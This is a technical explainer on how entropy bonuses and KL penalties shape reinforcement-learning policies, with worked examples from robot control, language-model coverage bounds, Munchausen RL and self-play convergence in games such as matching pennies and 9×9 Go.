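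To find out why, they changed the parameters of a trained policy slightly in many random directions and measured how the objective changed. Around the policy that went to the worse reward, the objective was almost flat. No direction they sampled improved it, but many did once they added an entropy bonus. They also moved the parameters in a straight line from the worse solution to the better one. The ordinary objective dropped sharply along the way before rising again, and the path was smoother when they made the policy more random and added the bonus.

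The researchers then tested simulated walking robots, whose policies chose actions from bell curves. They set the standard deviation directly instead of using an entropy bonus, and switched off the randomness when measuring performance. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one, policies trained with wider curves ended with two to eight times the reward of policies trained with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times higher at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1, because the curvature of the objective fluctuated less, which allowed larger updates.

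HalfCheetah, another running robot, gained little. All its policies reached similar final rewards, and changing the randomness barely altered the objective around the solutions. Ahmed and colleagues caution that their statistical power for fine comparisons was limited (their learning curves average five runs). The experiments also fixed the randomness directly, so they don't show which value of α would be best.

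A much larger study found that moderate randomness at the start of training often works best. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 design choices. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and performance was very sensitive to their initial standard deviation. A value of 0.5 worked best on every robot except Hopper, which did better with a higher value. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, starting with smaller weights in the policy's last layer improved performance by 66%. The smaller weights made the initial actions almost independent of what the agent observed.

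The study's scoring penalises lasting randomness, since it averages reward throughout training and leaves the randomness on during evaluation. Even so, the results on the starting policy bear on the choice of α, because they suggest that a designer can get much of the useful early variety from a good starting policy, without rewarding the agent for staying random afterwards.

### Tasks that need precise actions

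*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that an entropy bonus can also steer an agent away from the best action. In the paper's simplest example, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. The agent then picks again. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and anything else earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

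For continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the width of its range, which is negative when the width is less than 1. In the good state, the agent has to keep its actions within a range of width 0.2, which gives an entropy of −1.61. In the bad state, it can use the full width of 2, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If α is 1 and the rewards are 1 and −1, the good state is worth about 1 − 1.61 = −0.61 and the bad state about −1 + 0.69 = −0.31, so the bad state looks better despite its lower reward.

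The order reverses when α is below about 0.87. Even at α = 1, the exact optimal policy enters the bad state only 57% of the time. SAC did worse because its policy was a single bell curve, which settled in the middle of the range leading to the bad state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, learned the right choice without an entropy bonus.

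Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can exist in any task with continuous actions. At any state, they can insert states that leave the highest-reward policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularised optimum follow any distribution they choose, including the worst one. The inserted rewards depend on α, so the proof shows that traps are possible for every positive α but not that they are common.

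Experiments on six control tasks compared SAC, with α fixed at 0.2, against PPO with no entropy bonus. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. In these tasks, a small mistake can put the agent in a state it cannot recover from. SAC quickly learned to fly the drone with simplified dynamics but always failed with realistic dynamics.

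SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so these results alone do not show that entropy caused the failures. Two further tests give better evidence. First, the researchers trained a second value network on SAC's own data, without the entropy bonus. In one situation where the vehicle was about to leave its path, the second network gave high values only to a small set of actions, which included steering back. SAC's own network favoured a broad region of actions that took the vehicle further off course. The data therefore contained enough information to find the right action.

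Second, the researchers changed SAC so that it used the values without entropy wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. This corrected most of the vehicle's and the drone's mistakes. Adjusting α automatically, with one value for all states, helped on some of the hard tasks but did not match PPO.

SAC did better on the other three tasks: balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping. In the wall task, the agent earned reward for approaching a goal, with 500 for reaching it and −200 for hitting the wall. The PPO agent moved to the area just in front of the wall, where its policy narrowed, so it stopped trying the actions that led round either end. The SAC agent got past because its actions were more varied. In the hopping task, it leaned further forward than its current reward estimates justified, and this risk led to higher rewards later.

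### Exploring with a reference policy

A reference policy can make random search much more efficient by concentrating it on plausible actions. For example, if a reference presses the right button in the corridor 90% of the time, an agent that follows it reaches the reward in 12% of episodes.

Adding an entropy bonus makes this search worse. Until the agent finds the reward, the optimal policy with a KL penalty alone is the reference. With equal weights on entropy and KL, the optimal policy is the tempered reference, which presses the right button 75% of the time, so the success rate falls to about one episode in 315. If the reference pressed the right button only 10% of the time, the same bonus would help by raising that to 25%, but the agent would still need about a trillion episodes on average to find the reward.

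*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures how well a starting language model covers good replies. Its coverage coefficient is the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all prompts and replies y, where π* is the optimal policy with α = 0. This is roughly the number of replies you would have to draw from the reference to get a good one by chance. In the corridor, when β is close to zero, the coefficient is about 8 for the reference that is right 90% of the time and about a million for a uniform one.

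Foster and colleagues study algorithms that find replies by sampling from a model. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

min{coverage coefficient, exp(R_max/β)}

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The second quantity appears because the optimal policy can't raise any reply's probability by more than that factor. With R_max = 1, the factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. A smaller β therefore allows the policy to move further from the reference, but finding that policy may take much more computation.

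Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that selects informative replies, so a person or program has to score only a few even when coverage is poor. It must still generate enough replies to find the ones worth scoring. A simpler method that samples from its current policy and scores every reply lacks this advantage, because the same lower bound then applies to the number of replies it scores.

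Searching in smaller steps can reduce the problem. If the learner can return to a partial reply and try other continuations, and some other assumptions hold, the coverage of individual tokens matters instead of that of whole replies. In the corridor, a uniform reference has a coefficient of about a million for whole episodes but only 2 for a single button press.

These results apply to a simplified class of policies whose log-ratio to the reference is linear in fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Foster and colleagues do not include a separate entropy bonus, which would temper the reference and might improve its coverage of unusual answers.

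### What the regret bounds measure

Several recent papers prove that agents learn faster under a KL penalty. They usually measure regret, the total shortfall from the best policy's score over many rounds. The score in these papers is the regularised objective, and the best policy is the one that maximises it.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret after n rounds grows in proportion to (1/β) log n, apart from factors that depend on how complex the reward function is. Earlier bounds grew with √n. After a million rounds, √n is 1,000 and log n is about 14. But at β = 0.01, (1/β) log n is about 1,400, so the new bound has no advantage if the other factors are similar.

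The algorithm explores through optimism, adding a margin for uncertainty to each reward estimate so that it favours actions it knows little about. The KL penalty helps by reducing the loss from small errors in these estimates. With α = 0, a policy's score falls short of the maximum by βKL(π‖π*), which grows with the square of the error when the error is small. For example, with two actions and β = 1, misjudging the difference between their rewards by 0.1 lowers the score by at most about 0.00125. Without regularisation, an agent that always takes the action it believes to be better can lose up to 0.1.

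Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner that can ask what any action does in any state, so it has no need to explore. To come within ε of the regularised optimum, it needs a number of samples proportional to

KH³ / (ε max{ε, β})

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. K is the number of state-action pairs, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter. Without regularisation, the number is proportional to KH³/ε². With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and β = 1, regularisation therefore cuts the requirement by a factor of ten.

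The saving in samples applies to finding the regularised optimum, which is an easier target than the highest possible reward. When the reference is uniform, the regularised optimum lies within βH log n of the highest possible reward, where n is the number of actions. With four actions, this limit is 13.9 in the example, which guarantees nothing because the total reward can't exceed 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a β of about 0.007, and the required number of samples would then return to the unregularised rate.

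Liu's bound does not depend on the reference policy, because the learner can query actions that the reference almost never takes. The learner studied by Foster and colleagues sees such actions only when a model produces them, so coverage matters in that setting.

Very strong regularisation removes the need to learn, because the reference policy is already close to the regularised optimum. Liu proves that the gap is at most H³/(8β), which is 0.1 when H = 10 and β = 1,250.

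## What changes when the reference is the policy's own previous version?

Both weights affect the final policy when the reference is fixed, but when the reference is the policy's own previous version, β only slows the policy's changes and α determines which policy it converges to.

### The update rule

Let π_k be the policy after k updates and Q_k the current estimates of the action values. Each update maximises the usual objective with π_k as the reference, so the formula for the optimal policy becomes

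π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s)^w exp(Q_k(s, a)/T)

where w = β/(α + β) and T = α + β, as before. The same formula produced π_k from π_{k−1}, and so on back to the first policy. If the first policy is uniform, taking logarithms and substituting repeatedly gives

log π_{k+1} = [Q_k + wQ_{k−1} + w²Q_{k−2} + … + w^k Q_0]/T + constant

The policy therefore depends on every past estimate, with weights that shrink geometrically. When α is positive, 1/T equals (1 − w)/α, so we can also write

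π_{k+1} ∝ exp(h_k/α), with h_k = wh_{k−1} + (1 − w)Q_k

where h starts at zero and becomes a moving average of the action values. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, prove that the two forms are equivalent and base their analysis on the second.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, w is 0.9. The newest estimate has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. The latest ten estimates together have 65% of the weight, so the policy averages over about ten updates.

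Once the action values stop changing, the moving average settles at Q and the policy becomes proportional to exp(Q/α), which does not contain β. In a task with many steps, Q includes the entropy bonuses of later steps but no KL penalties, because a policy that has stopped changing has zero divergence from its previous version.

Suppose a program chooses between two actions worth 0.2 and 0, and starts by taking each half the time. The table shows how often it takes the better action.

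| α | β | Reference | After 1 update | After 10 | After 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Fixed, uniform | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Moving | 55% | 79% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Moving | 73% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Moving | 55% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 0.9 | Moving | 56% | 90% | almost 100% | 100% |

With a moving reference, cutting β from 0.9 to 0.1 gets the program to its limit of 88% much sooner, but does not change that limit. Doubling α lowers the limit to 73%. Changing α also has some effect on speed, because each update multiplies the remaining distance to the limit, measured in log-odds, by w, which depends on both α and β.

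The starting policy gradually loses influence too. If two actions are equally good and the starting policy favours one by five to one, ten updates with w = 0.9 reduce that ratio to about 1.75. An action that starts with zero probability still keeps zero probability.

A negative α is riskier here than with a fixed reference, because w is above 1 and every update amplifies the policy's existing preferences. With α = −0.1 and β = 1.1 in the two-action example, a policy that starts out taking the better action less than 12% of the time ends up never taking it.

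### Learning with no entropy bonus

When α is zero, w is 1 and past estimates never fade:

π_{k+1} ∝ exp([Q_0 + Q_1 + … + Q_k]/β)

All the estimates count equally, so random errors in them tend to cancel. Their sum keeps growing, which has the same effect as steadily lowering the temperature. The policy therefore approaches the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) also points out that the KL penalty vanishes at convergence, so nothing keeps the policy random.

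If two actions tie for best, their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the first policy. An entropy bonus of any size would eventually make the two probabilities equal.

### How much the averaging helps

Vieillard and colleagues study value iteration, a method that repeatedly recalculates every action value from the current values of later states. The recalculation is rarely exact, because the program sees only a sample of outcomes or its network fits the targets imperfectly. Let ε_j be the error at update j, with a separate entry for each state and action, and let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute entry. With α = 0, the action values of policy π_k fall short of the best possible ones by at most

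[2/(1 − γ)] ‖(ε_1 + … + ε_k)/k‖ + 4(r_max + β log n)/[(1 − γ)²k]

where n is the number of actions and r_max the largest reward in absolute value. For value iteration with no regularisation, the standard bound is

[2γ/(1 − γ)] Σ γ^(k−j) ‖ε_j‖ + 2γ^k r_max/(1 − γ)²

Positive and negative errors can offset each other in the KL version of the bound because it uses the size of the average error, whereas the standard bound adds up the sizes of the individual errors.

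Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and every update has an error of size 0.01. The error term in the standard bound approaches 198. The values of any two policies differ by at most 200, so this bound guarantees almost nothing. With the KL penalty, the error term is at most 2 even if the errors never cancel, and it tends to zero if they average to zero.

The KL penalty also slows learning. With four actions and β = 0.9, the second term of its bound is still about 90 after 1,000 updates, compared with 0.9 for the standard bound. It falls to about 9 after 10,000 updates. A smaller β reduces this term, but Vieillard and colleagues found in small simulated problems that larger values made learning slightly steadier but also slower. Their simulations drew one random outcome for each state and action at every update, and the KL version converged while unregularised value iteration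 did not.

The proof assumes that the program computes each new policy exactly, keeps its action values within the possible range and subtracts the KL penalty when it calculates them. The first assumption usually fails for neural networks, since the exact policy depends on all the earlier networks. For the errors to cancel, they must also average zero given everything that came before. A network that consistently overestimates an action will still do so after averaging. The bound takes the errors as given, so it doesn't cover how well the agent explores or how much data it needs.

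### What an entropy bonus costs

With a positive α, old estimates fade, so the averaging never covers more than a limited number of updates. Vieillard and colleagues prove a second bound for this case, in which a moving average replaces each error:

E_j = wE_{j−1} + (1 − w)ε_j

If the errors are independent and have the same variance, the standard deviation of E_j settles at √[(1 − w)/(1 + w)] times that of a single error, which is 23% for w = 0.9 and 7% for w = 0.99. More training does not reduce it further. With α = 0, the standard deviation of the average error is about 3% of that of a single error after 1,000 updates and is still falling. The second bound, like the standard one, grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), while the error term for α = 0 grows only in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

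In return, the effect of the starting point eventually shrinks faster than 1/k. This takes longer when w is larger, so a designer has to trade early speed against later accuracy.

The bonus also introduces a bias, because the updates now converge to the entropy-regularised optimum. As with a bonus alone, that policy's total reward can be up to α log n/(1 − γ) below the best possible. Vieillard and colleagues suggest making α very small and choosing β to keep w at the desired value. Changing the weights from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.001, 0.009) leaves w at 0.9 and cuts the largest possible loss a hundredfold, from 13.9 to 0.139 with four actions and γ = 0.99. Their analysis shows no benefit from the bonus to offset this loss, but it leaves out exploration and smoother optimisation, the usual reasons for wanting entropy.

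Another option is to lower the weight during training. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova, 2019) gives conditions under which a broad class of regularised methods then reaches the unregularised optimum. The rate depends on how quickly the weight falls. If α falls while β stays fixed, w rises towards 1, so the averaging covers more and more updates.

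### Conservative value iteration

Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya had already analysed the combination of both terms in 2019, under the name conservative value iteration. Their method stores a single number q(s, a) for each state and action instead of separate action values and a previous policy. Apart from a constant inside v, the update is

q_{k+1}(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v_k(s′)] + w[q_k(s, a) − v_k(s)]

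v_k(s) = T log Σ exp(q_k(s, a)/T)

The policy is proportional to exp(q_k/T), so the last bracket equals T times the log-probability of the action. Multiplying it by w gives β log π, so the update depends on the previous policy without storing it.

Their error bound contains the same kind of moving average as the later bound by Vieillard and colleagues. But their bound measures the distance from the unregularised optimum, so it does not show which policy error-free updates would reach.

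Kozuno and colleagues also limit how much the policy can change in one update, a result that *Cautious Policy Programming* quotes. The measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. If no update has an error larger than ε, the total variation between policy K and the next is at most √(1 − exp(−4B − 2C)), where

B = ε(1 − γ^K)/[(1 − γ)T]

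C = (r_max/T) Σ w^i γ^(K−1−i), with i running from 0 to K − 1

*Cautious Policy Programming* has the entropy share α/T where this report has w. This appears to be a mistake, because with α/T, C would not shrink to zero for a method with only an entropy bonus, even though such a method does converge.

The limit is loose at first. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1, weights of (0.1, 0.9) and no errors, it allows almost any change after 100 updates, and about 3% after 1,000. With errors of up to 0.01, it stays near 99% however many updates follow. *Cautious Policy Programming* sets the errors to zero for convenience and uses the limit to decide how much of each new policy to mix into the old one. It adds this step because performance can still drop after some updates, even with a KL penalty.

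### Munchausen reinforcement learning

Storing the previous policy is awkward when the policy is a neural network, because the network changes with every update. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) avoids this problem by adding a multiple of the policy's own log-probability to the reward.

"Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" starts from an algorithm with only an entropy bonus, whose temperature is T, and replaces the reward r with r + mT log π(a|s), where m is between 0 and 1. Since log π is higher for likelier actions, the change favours actions the agent is already likely to take. Most of the added term turns into a KL penalty, although it looks like an entropy penalty.

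To see why, let q_k be the network's values and define Q_k = q_k − mT log π_k, which removes the log-probability that the previous update added. The next policy maximises

Σ π(a) q_k(a) + TH(π)

Replacing q_k with Q_k + mT log π_k and splitting the entropy into two parts gives

Σ π(a) Q_k(a) + (1 − m)TH(π) − mT KL(π‖π_k)

The weights are therefore α = (1 − m)T and β = mT, and w is m. The same substitution in the equation for the values adds both terms there too. With exact arithmetic, the network's values match those of conservative value iteration up to a constant. The program gets each new policy by applying the softmax function to the network's values. When the list of actions is finite, it can compute the softmax exactly, which satisfies the assumption of exact policies that neural networks otherwise break.

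The experiments used m = 0.9 and T = 0.03, which gives α = 0.003 and β = 0.027. Each update in the theory corresponds to one refresh of the target network, so the policy averages over about ten refreshes. The target network is a periodically updated copy that supplies the learning targets.

Vieillard and colleagues added the term to two programs that learn Atari games, DQN and the more advanced IQN, and tested them on 60 games with three runs each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the median score rose from 71% to 124% for DQN and from 139% to 165% for IQN. IQN with the term also scored higher than Rainbow (150%), which they considered the best single-agent program of the time.

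The gain over DQN overstates the effect of the log-probability term, because the program with the term also used a different optimiser, the rule that adjusts the network's weights. Changing the optimiser alone made DQN competitive with C51, a stronger program. A fairer comparison keeps the new optimiser and removes only the term. Without the term, the program did no better than DQN with the new optimiser, whether its entropy weight was 0.03 or 0.003. With the term, it did clearly better than both versions without it. All these programs chose their moves greedily apart from occasional random ones, so a more random policy during play can't explain the difference.

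Another possible explanation, besides averaging, is that the term widens the gap between the network's values for the best action and the others, which makes the choice less sensitive to small errors. The published theorem gives a widening factor of (1 + m)/(1 − m), or 19 for m = 0.9, but the update implies 1/(1 − m), or 10. For example, in a single decision between actions worth 1 and 0, the gap g must satisfy g = 1 + 0.9g, so g = 10. A related method, advantage learning, widened the gap even more on the game Asterix but scored lower there (about 13,000 points against 20,000). A wide gap is therefore not enough by itself, although this is only one game.

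### Trust regions and clipping

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm, sets a hard limit on the KL divergence between consecutive policies rather than penalising it. Vieillard and colleagues classify it as a variant of the α = 0 case that leaves the KL penalty out of the action values. They note that the omission does not prevent convergence when α is zero. If the only regulariser is an entropy bonus, leaving it out of the values can give the update several fixed points.

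A learner that always uses the full extent of a hard limit on the divergence reacts as strongly to a tiny difference in value, which may be noise, as to a large one. If a policy takes two actions equally often, a limit of 0.01 lets it raise the probability of the better one to 57%, whether that action is better by 0.2 or by 0.002. This is equivalent to a β of 0.70 for the larger difference and 0.007 for the smaller. With β fixed at 0.9, the probability would rise to 56% for the larger difference but only to 50.06% for the smaller. TRPO puts the old policy first in the divergence, but for steps this small the order hardly matters.

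PPO usually neither limits nor penalises KL divergence. Its objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and once the ratio for a good action passes a threshold, typically 1.2, raising it further does not increase the objective. If every update stopped exactly at the threshold, an action would need at least 35 updates to go from 0.1% to 50%. But the ratio can still go past 1.2, because training on other actions changes the same network, and the clipped objective then does nothing to reduce it.

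Neither method changes which policies training can settle on. A policy that has stopped changing is well inside the limit and has a ratio of 1, so only the reward and any entropy bonus still act on it. *Cautious Policy Programming* questions whether trust regions explain the success of these algorithms. It says the limits used in practice are often too optimistic when there is noise, and cites evidence that much depends on details of the code.

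### Resetting a fixed reference

A designer can also keep the reference fixed for a while and then replace it with the current policy, as some language model developers do. Between replacements, the theory for a fixed reference applies. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) argues that value iteration with a fixed reference converges to the solution for that reference. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves a similar result for policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy. The proof assumes a finite number of actions and a bounded divergence from the reference.

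If training converges before each reset, a whole phase has the same effect as one update in the moving-reference formula. The table applies this to the mathematics question, where guessing earns a reward of 0 and algebra and diagrams each earn 1. The original reference chooses guessing 70% of the time, algebra 25% and diagrams 5%. Each entry gives the three probabilities in that order.

| Phases completed | α = 0, β = 1 | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 |
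|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46%, 45%, 9% | 30%, 48%, 22% |
| 2 | 24%, 63%, 13% | 15%, 51%, 34% |
| 10 | 0%, 83%, 17% | 6%, 47%, 47% |

With α = 0, two phases at β = 1 lead to the same policy as a single phase at β = 0.5. In general, N phases at β lead to the same policy as a single phase at β/N, so regularly resetting the reference gradually removes the KL penalty. This holds exactly for single decisions and for whole replies without discounting. In tasks with random events it is only a guide, because the action values also change from phase to phase.

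With an entropy bonus, the policy instead approaches the policy that is optimal without a reference. The original preference for algebra over diagrams disappears, and guessing keeps 6% of the probability no matter how many resets follow.

Resets therefore suit a designer who wants β to keep each phase of training stable. They are a poor choice if the original reference is supposed to protect against errors in the reward, because each reset sets the measured divergence to zero and the penalty no longer reflects how far the policy has already moved from the original. If training stops before a phase converges, the policy moves less in that phase, but the penalty still excludes that movement after the next reset.

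## Why do agents that learn by playing themselves use both terms?

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent changes whenever it does. An action that won before an update may lose after it, and the action values may never settle, even if the agent estimates them perfectly. The entropy bonus gives the two players a single pair of policies to settle on, and the KL penalty keeps their updates from overshooting that pair.

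### Why greedy learners go round in circles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose both players start with heads, and each then plays the best reply to the other's last choice. The matcher stays on heads while the opponent moves to tails. The matcher then moves to tails, the opponent goes back to heads, and after four rounds both are where they began. Each wins half the rounds, but anyone who knew the pattern could beat either player every time.

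In the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, both players choose heads half the time. Learning more cautiously is not enough to reach it. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer*, a paper on learning in games with hidden information, that the learning dynamics behind policy-gradient methods are known to cycle instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium.

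### A single target

With an entropy bonus, the players aim for a quantal response equilibrium instead, a concept that the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player maximises its average payoff plus α times the entropy of its own policy, given what the other player does. Each policy therefore satisfies

π(a) ∝ exp(u(a)/α)

where u(a) is the average payoff of action a against the other player's policy. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, but every action keeps some probability. As α falls to zero, this equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

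A zero-sum game can have many Nash equilibria, for example when two actions are interchangeable, but it has only one quantal response equilibrium for each positive α. If there were two, combining one player's policy from the first with the opponent's policy from the second would give another equilibrium, as it always does in a zero-sum game. A player would then have two different best policies against the same opponent, which the entropy bonus rules out.

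### How the weights affect the chase

A unique target does not guarantee that the players reach it. Let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the opponent show heads, and let x and y be the corresponding log-odds. If each player uses its own current policy as the reference, the moving-reference update becomes

x_new = [βx + 2(2q − 1)]/(α + β)

y_new = [βy − 2(2p − 1)]/(α + β)

The matcher moves towards whatever the opponent currently favours, and the opponent moves away from whatever the matcher favours. When both are close to even odds, 2(2q − 1) is approximately y and 2(2p − 1) is approximately x. Each update then turns the point (x, y) around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from it by

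√(β² + 1)/(α + β)

The players converge if this factor is below 1, which is the same as requiring α(α + 2β) > 1.

| α | β | Distance after one update | Outcome near the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | × 1.41 | Spirals outwards |
| 0 | 10 | × 1.005 | Spirals outwards slowly |
| 0.5 | 0 | × 2 | Spirals outwards |
| 0.3 | 1 | × 1.09 | Spirals outwards |
| 0.5 | 1 | × 0.94 | Converges |
| 0.5 | 2 | × 0.89 | Converges faster |
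| 0.1 | 10 | × 0.995 | Converges very slowly |

A KL penalty alone slows the spiral but cannot reverse it, because the factor stays above 1 however large β is. An entropy bonus alone reverses the spiral only if α is above 1. With α = 0.5 and no KL penalty, the players end up in a loop much like the greedy one, each swinging between showing heads 98% of the time and showing tails 98% of the time.

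Using both terms allows a smaller α, but the updates then need a larger β to converge. At α = 0.5, β must exceed 0.75, and at α = 0.1 it must exceed 4.95. Convergence is also slower, even with β = 1/α, the fastest choice for each α. The distance then halves in about 6 updates at α = 0.5 and about 139 at α = 0.1.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of update in general zero-sum games and called it magnetic mirror descent. Each player maximises its average payoff minus two penalties. One is α times the KL divergence from a fixed policy, the magnet, and the other is β times the KL divergence from its own current policy. With a uniform magnet, the first penalty is an entropy bonus apart from a constant. (They write 1/η for β and call η the step size.)

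They prove that, in games where each player makes a single decision, the policies converge to the quantal response equilibrium if

αβ ≥ L²

where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Both players must know their exact average payoffs at every update. The divergence from the equilibrium then shrinks at each update by at least the factor β/(α + β), which is the reference exponent w.

In a zero-sum game, the payoffs alone would carry the players around the equilibrium, neither towards it nor away from it. The magnet pulls them inwards with strength α. However, each player responds to its opponent's previous policy, and this delay pushes the players outwards with strength at most L²/β. In the proof, the inward pull overcomes this push when α is at least L²/β.

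Ota and colleagues state the condition as αβ > ‖R‖², where R is the payoff matrix and ‖R‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For matching pennies, ‖R‖ is 2 and L is 1, so their version requires αβ to exceed 4, while the original theorem only requires it to be at least 1.

### A weaker condition

Ota and colleagues call their own algorithm KLENT, after its KL and entropy terms. Its policy update is the one above with a uniform magnet, and they prove that it converges when

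α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4

Like the calculation for matching pennies, the proof replaces the update with its linear approximation around the equilibrium and checks that this approximation shrinks distances. The factor of 1/4 appears because a small change in the scores changes the softmax output by at most half as much, and the calculation applies this bound to both players' policies.

Ota and colleagues tested the condition by running matching pennies with many pairs of weights, and the boundary between convergence and failure matched the formula. With β = 1, the policies converged at α = 0.5, where the left-hand side is 1.25, and oscillated indefinitely at α = 0.3, where it is 0.69. The converging pair has αβ = 0.5, so it fails both versions of the earlier condition.

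The new condition guarantees convergence only from policies that start close enough to the equilibrium, whereas the theorem of Sokota and colleagues has no such restriction. The new condition can also be harder to satisfy than their original one, because ‖R‖ tends to grow with the number of actions and L does not. If each player has 16 actions and every payoff is 1 or −1, ‖R‖ is at least 4, so α(α + 2β) must exceed 4. With α = 0.1 and β = 10, it is only 2.01, although the product of the weights meets the original condition. Ota and colleagues also prove a more precise version that avoids this problem by using the probabilities at the equilibrium.

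### Games in which players take turns

In chess or Go, players move in turn and see the whole board. For games like these that always end within a fixed number of moves, Ota and colleagues prove that KLENT converges for any positive α. The last decision in a game has fixed payoffs, so its policy settles first. The values at the decision before it then settle, so its policy does too, and so on back to the opening. The proof assumes the program eventually learns the correct value of every action.

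The theory was tested on a counting game in which players alternately add 1 or 2 to a running total, and whoever reaches 7 wins. After 2,000 training games, the learned policy and values matched the theory, and positions near the end of the game had settled first. The test used α = 1, which leaves a lot of randomness in the policy. At a total of 5, adding 2 wins immediately and adding 1 lets the opponent win, yet the equilibrium policy adds 2 only 88% of the time.

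Matching pennies is therefore a poor guide to the weights that board games need. KLENT's board-game weights, α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, give α(α + 2β) = 0.0069, so they would fail badly in matching pennies, even though the largest payoff is 1 in both cases. In board games, the KL penalty mainly has to limit abrupt changes while the program's estimates are still wrong.

### Results on five board games

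Strong board-game programs usually follow AlphaZero, which searches many continuations before each move and trains its network on the results. KLENT trains without this search. One part of its network estimates the value of every move, another stores the policy, and the formula for the optimal policy combines the two.

Ota and colleagues trained it on Animal Shogi (a small version of Japanese chess), Gardner Chess (on a 5 × 5 board), 9 × 9 Go, Hex and Othello, using the same weights for all five. They measured training effort in simulator evaluations, which count every position the game simulator produces, including those inside a search. Each program then played 1,024 games against a fixed opponent, and neither side searched ahead.

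KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% after 75 million evaluations. The strongest rival, Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant designed to use less search, needed 300 million. KLENT was about level with the search-based programs in Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess and well ahead in 9 × 9 Go, Hex and Othello. Ota and colleagues connect this pattern to the number of legal moves, which averages 42 in 9 × 9 Go and 91 in Hex but fewer than 10 in the two chess-like games. Othello doesn't fit, because KLENT was well ahead even though the game averages only 8 legal moves.

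KLENT also kept its advantage when the trained programs could search during play. After 800 million training evaluations, and with 800 simulated continuations per move, KLENT won 77% of its games on average, compared with 54% for Gumbel AlphaZero and 32% for AlphaZero. Gumbel AlphaZero scored slightly higher than KLENT in Animal Shogi.

In these comparisons, AlphaZero ran 32 simulations per move during training, but about 8 worked better in 9 × 9 Go. Ota and colleagues report that KLENT was substantially stronger than even this better version of AlphaZero for the same training budget. On the full 19 × 19 board, KLENT was competitive with a tuned AlphaZero but not clearly better.

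The KLENT paper claims only that KLENT learns efficiently. Its results don't show that KLENT would end up stronger with unlimited computing power, and it says that search may still be the better choice for a developer with thousands of processors. A win rate against one fixed opponent is also a poor measure of how well an expert could exploit the program's weaknesses.

### What happens without each term

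Removing the entropy bonus made performance much worse in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate rose to 75% and then declined. Policy entropy fell quickly to almost zero, so the program kept playing nearly the same moves against itself. Ota and colleagues conclude that the program needed to explore more. A program that rarely varies its play also gets little practice against the moves a different opponent might choose.

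Removing the KL penalty also hurt performance, especially in 9 × 9 Go. The policy changed more at each update, as measured by its KL divergence from the stored policy. With β = 0, the program chooses moves from its latest value estimates alone. The total temperature also drops from 0.13 to 0.03, which makes the policy more than four times as sensitive to those estimates. Testing β = 0 with a higher α would help separate the two effects, although the higher α would also favour a more random policy.

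Further tests on 9 × 9 Go suggest that the exact weights matter less than having enough regularisation in total. Ota and colleagues tried nine pairs, with α from 0.01 to 0.1 and β from 0.03 to 0.3. Performance dropped notably only when both weights were at their lowest, probably because the policy became too sharp.

Other details of the algorithm mattered a great deal, as these win rates after 800 million evaluations show:

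| Version tested on 9 × 9 Go | Win rate |
|---|---|
| KLENT | 89% |
| Forward KL penalty instead of reverse | 61% |
| Entropy bonus only, counted as part of the reward | 14% |
| Munchausen DQN | 2% |
| One shared output for policy and values | 1% |

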